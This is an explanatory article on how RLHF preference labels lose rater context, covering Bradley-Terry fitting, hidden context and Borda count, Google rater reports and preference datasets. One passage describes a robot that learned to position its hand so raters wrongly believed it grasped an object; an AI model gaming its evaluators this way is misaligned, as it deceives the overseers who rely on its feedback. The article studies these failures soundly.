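# What situational information is lost when human feedback becomes a training label

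## What does a feedback label record, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most of the questions a chatbot receives, while nearly anyone can read two answers and pick one. The people who pick are called raters, annotators or labelers, and many are contractors. Each judgement is stored as a label, which usually records only which of two responses the rater preferred. It leaves out how much the rater knew about the subject, how long they had to decide, what instructions they followed, what reader they pictured and how much they expected a mistake to matter, though a change in any of these might have reversed the judgement.

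*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can infer what people want from what they choose. An economist who sees a shopper buy the more expensive of two lamps would also want to know whether the shopper had noticed the cheaper one. RLHF datasets rarely let researchers check this kind of detail about a rater's choice.

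### From one judgement to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known description of the process. It explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors first wrote example answers to train GPT-3 on. They then read prompts, many of them typed by customers into OpenAI's test interface, and ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each. Each pair of responses in a ranking became one comparison for training, so a ranking of four produced six comparisons and a ranking of nine produced 36.

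The training record of a comparison keeps only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for building preference datasets cheaply, still stores every comparison this way, although a large language model does the rating.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, starts from the original version, in which every item has a positive strength $p$ and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative, and makes the probability depend only on the difference between two scores:

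$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, gives response $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

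Training searches for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of triples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss on that triple is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected response two points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and training adjusts the parameters to correct the error.

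In the last step the language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy from before this step, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. No person reads these new responses during the step. The score stands in for the rater.

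None of the three formulas refers to the rater or the circumstances of the judgement. The standard account treats feedback as a function of a human, an example and random noise. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues replace this with a function of what the human was actually shown, which human it was, and the context in which that person gave the feedback. A dataset of triples records the example but none of these three factors, so their effects act as noise in the reward model's training data.

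### Google's Bard raters in 2023

Press reports from 2023 on the raters behind Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, illustrate the conditions under which people can make these judgements. The reports date from when Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT and are no guide to its present practice. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with six contract workers and on internal documents. The workers assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, some for as little as $14 an hour, and some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes. Google instructed them to look for misleading content using "current knowledge or quick web search". The guidelines for rating helpfulness included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One example in the instructions covered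 the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Other accounts describe different tasks. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarizes reporting by Insider, describes raters reading a prompt and two chatbot responses and picking the better one. They had 60 seconds to several minutes for each task, and some guessed on technical topics. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a task that supplied a question, an AI-generated response and a few target sentences with their sources. In Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023), Ed Stackhouse, a rater who wrote to Congress about the work, complained of having two minutes for something that would take 15 to verify.

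Google disputed parts of this. It told Alba that workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output, and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy. The workforce at the contractor GlobalLogic has also grown, from 25 "super raters" in 2023 to almost 2,000, including specialists such as physics PhDs, according to a 2025 Guardian report reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

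This hypothetical case combines the lisinopril question, the three-minute deadline and the sentence about fact checks, which no report documents together in one task. A rater sees two answers about the dose. One gives a single figure in a confident sentence. The other gives a range and ends by warning that the dose depends on how well the patient's kidneys work. The rater picks the first, which is specific and easy to follow. The reports do not cover how Google stored its ratings, so the right-hand column below uses the standard triple.

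| What surrounded the judgement | What the triple contains |
|---|---|
| A question about the dose of lisinopril | The question |
| Two answers, one short and confident, one longer with a warning at the end | Both answers, marked "chosen" and "rejected" |
| A rater with no medical training | Nothing |
| Three minutes to decide | Nothing |
| Guidelines that required no rigorous fact check | Nothing |
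| Doubt in the rater's mind | Nothing |
| A patient, a nurse or a student as the likely reader | Nothing beyond the wording of the question |

A pharmacist might have spent half an hour on the same pair, checked both answers against the prescribing information and also picked the first, perhaps because the second got the dose range wrong. The resulting triple would be identical, and both judgements would carry the same weight in the reward model. If Google was right that some raters were scoring tone, their labels would be valid only as judgements of tone, and the triple would not show whether a label was based on tone or on the dose.

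### How the context could reverse the choice

The same example can show how each kind of context might have led to the opposite label.

| Context | One way it could reverse the choice |
|---|---|
| Expertise | A layperson picks the confident figure; a pharmacist sees that it is too high for some patients and picks the range. |
| Time | In three minutes the clearer answer wins; in 15 the rater looks up the drug and finds that the other is right. |
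| Instructions and display | "Pick the more direct answer" favours the first and "pick the safer answer" the second; a screen that cuts off long responses hides the warning. |
| Intended user | A patient who has a prescription wants one plain sentence; a nurse checking a chart needs the range. |
| Stakes | For a quiz question a slip costs nothing; for someone about to take a tablet, the warning matters most. |

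When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the labelers for InstructGPT put helpfulness first while producing training data. In the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The same pair of responses could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages of the project. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that their labelers had not written the prompts and might misread what the user intended. They had earlier asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

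Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged flat renderings of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the viewer and the object instead of moving toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference on the screen.

Google's guidelines include a sample answer about Michael Jackson that dates the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and they class the error as minor for that question. This seems reasonable for a film, where little is at stake. Applying the same tolerance to a question about medication would be a much worse call, and a label does not record which tolerance the rater applied.

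### Where the information disappears

Context can be lost before anyone records it, during dataset assembly, or during training. The stage matters because later analysis can't recover context that nobody recorded, but a column that the training code ignores is still available to use.

Ordinary feedback datasets leave out much of the rating process, including how raters read the responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured some of this reading behaviour. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from a public set of helpfulness judgements, using a mouse to uncover blurred text as they read. They disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses and re-read something in 54% of trials. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between raters, and long reading times with lower agreement. In the lisinopril case, the warning is at the end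 of the longer answer, and an ordinary dataset wouldn't show whether the rater got that far. Mouse movements only approximate eye movements, and these were online participants who earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so the exact rates may not carry over to commercial rating work.

The rater's criteria often go unrecorded too, sometimes because nobody fixed them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many protocols underspecify how raters should judge, especially when the raters are experts, and leave the reward model to infer the criteria from the choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters who share the same values can still read a word like "helpful" differently, and that an unsure rater who must answer anyway may record a preference they don't have. Even where detailed instructions exist, outsiders seldom see them. According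 to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the same course, OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them.

Other information is recorded in the raw files but lost when someone merges votes or datasets. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes MultiPref, a preference dataset that includes, for each vote, whether the rater was an expert or a crowdworker, how long they took and how strongly they felt. Its official labels keep only the majority verdict, so a narrow split and a unanimous choice look the same. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such disagreement often reflects real differences in values, and recommends keeping each rater's label separately. Anthropic's first raters used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but the developers reduced it to a binary signal to train the reward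 model (Lambert, *Preference Data*). Combining whole datasets probably loses similar information, since the fields they all share tend to be the prompt and the two responses.

A dataset may also retain context that the model never receives. Ouyang and colleagues collected a seven-point quality score and flags for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, but their reward model took in only a prompt and a response. Lambert describes this as normal practice, with nearly everyone training on chosen and rejected pairs and storing any ratings separately. Some training methods do use the strength of a preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the loss so that a strong preference required a wider gap between scores, but it dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times to infer how strong a preference was, comparing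 each rater only with themselves because some people read faster than others. Their method makes the scores more informative, but the finished reward model still receives no information about who judged or how fast. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, leaves "context-dependent training paradigms" to future work.

### Other kinds of feedback

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model itself to make the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. Because DPO trains on the same triples, it is missing the same information.

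Ratings carry a little more information, because a score from one to five expresses degree. But the score doesn't show whether a four came from a specialist or from someone in a hurry, and Casper and colleagues warn that people calibrate such scores poorly and inconsistently. Some developers then pair a high-rated response with a lower-rated one, so the data again records only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

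A thumbs-up button records one bit about one response, and methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train on that bit directly. These clicks have one advantage over contractors' ratings, since the person who clicks is often the person who asked and has a real use for the answer. But the click doesn't record that use, and a patient's thumbs-up for a confident wrong dose counts the same as a pharmacist's for a correct one. A written critique could explain the difference, but Lambert reports that developers seldom use such feedback in practice.

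## What does a reward model learn when the context is missing?

A patient and a pharmacist may rank the same two answers in opposite orders, but a standard reward model has to give each answer a single score. Training therefore combines their judgements by some rule, even if the developer hasn't thought about which one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call any information that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". They proved that when the data contain hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count.

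### From hidden context to Borda count

For a fixed prompt, let $u(a,z)$ be the utility of response $a$ in context $z$, meaning how good the response is in that situation. The context could be the rater's identity, the criterion in the instructions, the day of the week or a passing lapse of attention. A rater picks whichever response has the higher utility in the context at hand, and picks at random if the two are equal. The dataset leaves out $z$, so even someone with unlimited labels for responses $a$ and $b$ can learn only how often $a$ wins across all the contexts in the data:

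$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating a random member of the set $\mathcal{A}$ of candidate responses, where a response that meets itself counts as a tie:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the link. Suppose that labels are unlimited, that raters compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give any response any score $r$. At the scores that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every response $a$ this means

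$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$ if it meets each candidate once. The right side is the number of wins the raters give it, which equals $|\mathcal{A}|\,B(a)$. The function $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$. Since $f(r(a)) = |\mathcal{A}|\,B(a)$, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

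Real reward models only approximate this result, because they have limited data and use the same parameters for every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater if it is restricted to a linear function of fixed features.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that builds an AI assistant to help high school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which responses they prefer, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. Low-income students then lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

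The utilities in this table are illustrative. Mentioning the grant lowers a high-income student's utility by one unit, because it takes up space, and raises a low-income student's utility by 20.

| Response | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | −1 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Leaves it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average favours mentioning the grant by $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units. But a label records only which response a student chose, so the response with the grant wins 20% of the comparisons. With only two responses, the Bradley-Terry model can match this rate exactly:

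$$\sigma(r_{\text{mention}} - r_{\text{omit}}) = 0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\text{mention}} - r_{\text{omit}} = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx -1.39$$

Collecting more labels only brings the estimate closer to −1.39. Raising the benefit from 20 units to 2,000 doesn't change the estimate either, because the low-income students already choose the grant every time. Merging votes into a majority label before training, as MultiPref's official labels do, would make the problem worse because every label would then favour leaving the grant out. Halpern and colleagues show that merging votes this way replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in pairwise majority votes.

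Reinforcement learning can turn this modest difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised solution, the trained model's probability of giving response $y$ is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The odds of mentioning the grant fall to a quarter of their original value if $\beta$ is 1, and to about a millionth if $\beta$ is 0.1.

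The example assumes students never choose by mistake. Suppose instead that each student follows a personal Bradley-Terry model with the utilities in the table. High-income students pick the response with the grant 27% of the time and low-income students almost always pick it, so that response wins 41.5% of the comparisons overall. The fitted difference is −0.34, which is closer to zero than before but still has the wrong sign. Noisy choices carry some information about how strongly people feel, but a probability can't go above 1, so a gain of 20 units counts for hardly more than a gain of five.

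### How Borda count differs from a majority vote

The college-aid result matches what most students preferred, which was to skip the grant, but Borda count doesn't always follow the majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, it goes against both the majority and the average.

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
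| B | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 in every context | 2 | 0.33 |

Response A beats B in 60% of comparisons and beats C in 60%, so a majority prefers it to either. B beats C in 90%, which is enough to raise its Borda count above A's. The fitted scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, which imply that A would beat B only 46% of the time.

The fit is wrong about A and B because no set of three scores can reproduce all three win rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training instead finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the observed ones, measured by KL divergence, with more weight on the pairs that raters compared more often.

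This weighting makes the ranking depend on which responses the developer sampled. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe a case with two equally common types of user and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as competing responses and estimating utilities from how people answered. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. Survey questions have a short, fixed list of options, so the proportion of rankings affected could be quite different for chatbot responses.

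Borda count has some merits as a way of settling disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals a response's average percentile among the candidates across all contexts. Using percentiles limits the effect of extreme utilities, which hurts the low-income students but also prevents a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result, as it could if the model maximised average utility. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours responses most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and that critics find the winners bland. Shirali and colleagues give the example of medium-length summaries, which can win when one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones.

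Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants one response to win can help it by voting against its closest rival, even in comparisons where they prefer the rival.

### When the missing context does no harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility. Let $\bar u(a)$ be the average utility of response $a$ over all contexts, and let the residual $\epsilon(a) = u(a,z) - \bar u(a)$ be how much context $z$ raises or lowers the utility from that average. The result holds if the residuals are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and if small differences between them are possible.

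A tired rater who is equally likely to misjudge any response adds noise to the labels, but the better response still wins more often across many labels. Context that raises every response's score by the same amount is also harmless, because it cancels out when responses are compared.

The college-aid example breaks the condition because the residual for mentioning the grant is −4.2 for high-income students and 16.8 for low-income students, while the residual for leaving it out is always zero. Much of the context in the lisinopril example would break it too. A three-minute deadline affects a long answer more than a short one, and a lack of medical training matters most when an answer contains an error that only a specialist would notice. Collecting more labels averages out mistakes only if they are equally likely to favour either kind of response.

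### Why comparisons can't reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover average utility from comparison labels alone. Their proof uses two imaginary populations, in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, response B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. B wins half of the comparisons in both populations. An algorithm given only comparisons must therefore produce the same ranking for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

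The raters in this proof never make mistakes. Noisy raters reveal a little more, because someone with a weak preference chooses less consistently. But Halpern and colleagues explain that the average still can't be recovered unless the probability of choosing a response is a linear function of the difference in utility, and Shirali and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for any continuous model of choice. Populations with different averages can produce the same win rate. In the college-aid example with noisy students, the response that mentions the grant won 41.5% of comparisons. It would win the same share if every student lost about 0.34 units from the mention, but the average would then be −0.34 instead of 3.2.

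Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce average utility. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(s\,(u(a)-u(b)))$, where a larger $s$ means that choices follow utility more strictly. If each rater gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $s/2$. When $s$ is 10, any method therefore delivers no more than about a fifth of the best achievable average for some population. For large $s$, standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about $s$, and limiting how far the model may drift can make the distortion grow exponentially with $s$.

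These are worst cases, and the typical loss may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's chatbot data as if it came from three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the three types' average utility. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%.

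Anonymous comparisons are not enough to recover the average. Numerical ratings would be enough if people calibrated them well, because a least-squares fit to them converges on the average. Knowing that two judgements came from the same rater also helps. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much utilities vary between people and correct the training accordingly. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences in a population. Response times can also help, because they give some indication of how strong a preference is.

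### Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which each conversation has two possible final responses. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in one part of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other. The input to a reward model trained on both parts doesn't include the rater's criterion, so the criterion is hidden context.

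With the original labels, though, the prompt often revealed the hidden criterion. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Reward models trained on the combined data learned to distinguish the two types of prompt and scored the responses accordingly. This is an important qualification to the theory, since a missing column does little damage if the prompt contains the same information. To remove the clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the original rater's criterion instead, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time.

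They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B, a small open language model from Meta. They tested these reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. ChatGPT and Claude wrote the responses, and each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

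| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The merged model kept most of the helpfulness-only model's accuracy, but it scored the harmful response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with 7 for the harmlessness-only model. A harmful response that does what the user asked is more helpful than a refusal, so the helpfulness labels raise its score. The merged model has no information showing that raters were answering a different question when they gave those labels.

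This is good evidence that merging criteria can make a reward model favour harmful answers, but weaker evidence about today's assistants. The models date from 2023, and the relabelling made the conflict sharper than in the original data. The researchers scored existing responses but didn't train an assistant on the scores. They also didn't include a reward model that received the criterion as an input, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a model would have improved on 25.1%.

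### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which works even if nobody recorded the context. It replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores. The spread of the distribution represents how much a response's value varies with the hidden context, so it needn't shrink as the dataset grows.

In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $m(a)$ and a variance $v(a)$ for each response, which define a normal distribution. If a rater preferred $a$ to $b$, the loss is

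$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(a)-m(b)}{\sqrt{v(a)+v(b)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A large variance brings the predicted chance of winning closer to 50%, so the model can lower its loss by giving a wide distribution to a response that raters judge inconsistently. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In a synthetic test, a coin flip determined the value of some options and had no effect on the others, and the method gave wide distributions to the right ones. The scores of an ordinary reward model in the same test closely followed Borda count, as the theorem predicts.

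The distributions also provide a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[m(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[m(a)] + \mathbb{E}[v(a)]}$$

The measure $r^2$ is the share of the variation in utility that the prompt and response explain, and the method attributes the rest to hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the merged data. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions correctly gave the merged data the lowest value, but their values differ enough that 0.53 is the result for the merged data in one and for the harmlessness labels in the other. A developer could use $r^2$ to compare datasets under the same version, but a single value is hard to interpret and doesn't identify which context is missing.

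To make the reward model more cautious, the researchers also ranked responses by the 1% quantile of their score distributions instead of the average. This is the score that the model gives a response only a 1% chance of falling below. A response that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by another has a wide distribution and therefore a low quantile. Ranking by the quantile, the categorical version preferred the harmful response in 13.4% of the jailbreak pairs, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness, and the mean-and-variance version did so in 20.3%. The improvement came entirely from using the quantile, since the same two models preferred the harmful response in 32.1% and 30.5% of pairs when they ranked by averages, which is worse than the ordinary reward model's 25.1%.

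Caution suits jailbreaks because the thing to avoid is a harmful answer. In the college-aid example, a cautious model's choice depends on how losses are counted. If leaving out the grant counts as no loss to anyone, the worst result of mentioning it is a loss of one unit, so a cautious model leaves it out. If leaving it out counts as a loss of 20 units for low-income students, and mentioning it as no loss to them, a cautious model mentions it. Students would make the same choices under either description, so the labels can't show which is right.

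Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) later objected, in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, that distributional preference learning ignores the rater's identity across judgements because it averages over $z$ separately for each response. Suppose half of the users get one unit of utility from each of A and B and nothing from C, while the other half get one unit from C only. Each option then has the same distribution, an equal chance of 1 or 0. But a sequence of A and B gives two units to one group and none to the other, while a sequence of B and C gives everyone one unit. Distributional preference learning can't distinguish the fair sequence from the unfair one.

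Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues see this as a problem for tasks with many steps, but accept that it isn't one for single chatbot replies, where the distribution for one response is enough to show how risky it is. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, raise a related objection, that a distribution can show that users disagree about a response but can't predict what a particular user would think of it. Their own method infers a user's preferences from several of that person's labels. It needs no other information about the person, but the dataset has to record which labels came from the same rater.

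The alternative from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trains a set of complete reward models, each of which fits a different combination of the labels. On the jailbreak test, the harmful response scored higher in 17.6% of pairs using the average score across the set, and in 15.0% using the 10% quantile. The lower rate is still about three pairs more than the cautious categorical model's 13.4%, so keeping each set of preferences together brought no clear advantage on single replies.

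## Does it matter who gave the judgement and what they knew?

A pharmacist and a layperson could disagree about the two lisinopril answers for either of two reasons. The layperson may not realise that the dose in the confident answer is too high for some patients. Or both may know this, but the pharmacist thinks any answer about a dose needs a warning, while the layperson wants a plain figure. Explaining the error would change the layperson's choice in the first case but not in the second.

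People easily miss errors in medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants read answers from doctors and from an AI system, and rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes preference pairs that people without specialist knowledge couldn't easily judge. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) pointed out in *The Expertise Problem* that a person's knowledge also varies from one part of a task to another, but RLHF methods assumed that all feedback came from the same distribution.

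Experts and lay readers can also disagree about literary writing because they value different things, without either group being mistaken. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training and 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers preferred the quality of the human writing by a factor of about eight, while the general readers favoured the AI writing by a factor of 1.8. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that a cluster of mostly lay readers prioritised qualities such as readability and varied vocabulary.

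A single stored vote can't distinguish a missed error from a different standard. A formula from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) helps to show why. Let $q$ be the probability that the response the rater chose is truly the better one, and let $w$ be the probability that the rater's label matches the true preference. The probability of the recorded label is then

$$wq + (1-w)(1-q)$$

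Swapping $w$ and $q$ doesn't change the label's probability. It is 0.26 whether a reliable rater ($w=0.9$) chooses a response that is probably worse ($q=0.2$) or an unreliable rater ($w=0.2$) chooses one that is probably better ($q=0.9$). The method gets around this by assuming that most labels are reliable and treating the few that don't fit as suspect. This works well for slips, but labels from an expert with unusual standards may not fit either.

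### The Gemini skip rule

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its instructions for contractors who rated Gemini's responses. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the old guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," and told raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who could previously have skipped a niche question about cardiology. Raters could now skip a task only if it was missing information, such as the full prompt or response, or if it contained harmful content that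 required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to give the task to someone better.

Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. McNamara said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to measure how well Google's systems work "when taken in aggregate", according to the statement reproduced in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). Google also told Engadget that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would assess only the parts they understood.

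This is a reasonable defence for some kinds of feedback, since someone who knows nothing about cardiology can still see that an answer is badly organised. The old rule threw that feedback away. But a skipped task leaves a gap in the data, while a rating from someone who couldn't check the facts may look the same as a cardiologist's.

The effect of a rater's note about what they didn't understand depends on how the developer uses it. Raters enter the note in the rating system, but the reports don't describe what Google does with it. A standard triple has no field for the note, and an ordinary reward model wouldn't receive it even if a developer kept it in another column. The developer could use the note to drop or discount the rating, but would first need to know which parts of the answer the rater had understood. A single overall preference doesn't separate an answer's layout from its medical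 content, so discounting it would lose useful feedback on the layout along with the guess about the medical content.

### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

MultiPref lets researchers check how much the choice of raters matters, both for individual labels and for the aggregates Google mentioned. The dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. Its creators assumed raters within each group wouldn't vary, but Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

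Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since people don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. These participants were judging a different kind of response, so the rates are only a rough comparison.

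Each group had two raters, so when they disagreed there was no majority, and the result depended on how the analyst broke the tie. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. A second dataset, MT-Bench, allowed a similar comparison between the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited.

| Dataset | Groups | Pairs | Groups gave different labels | Groups chose opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
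|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Creators and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% | 0 of 6 |

The labels counted as different include cases where one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. On the full MultiPref dataset, the groups picked opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of cases, depending on the rule for breaking ties.

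The 9.2% doesn't prove that expertise caused the disagreement. Suppose all four raters came from the same population, nobody called a tie, and each rater picked the better response 82% of the time. Among items where each pair of raters agreed internally, the two pairs would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. A second pair of crowdworkers on each item would show how much of the difference is ordinary noise, but MultiPref has only one such pair per item.

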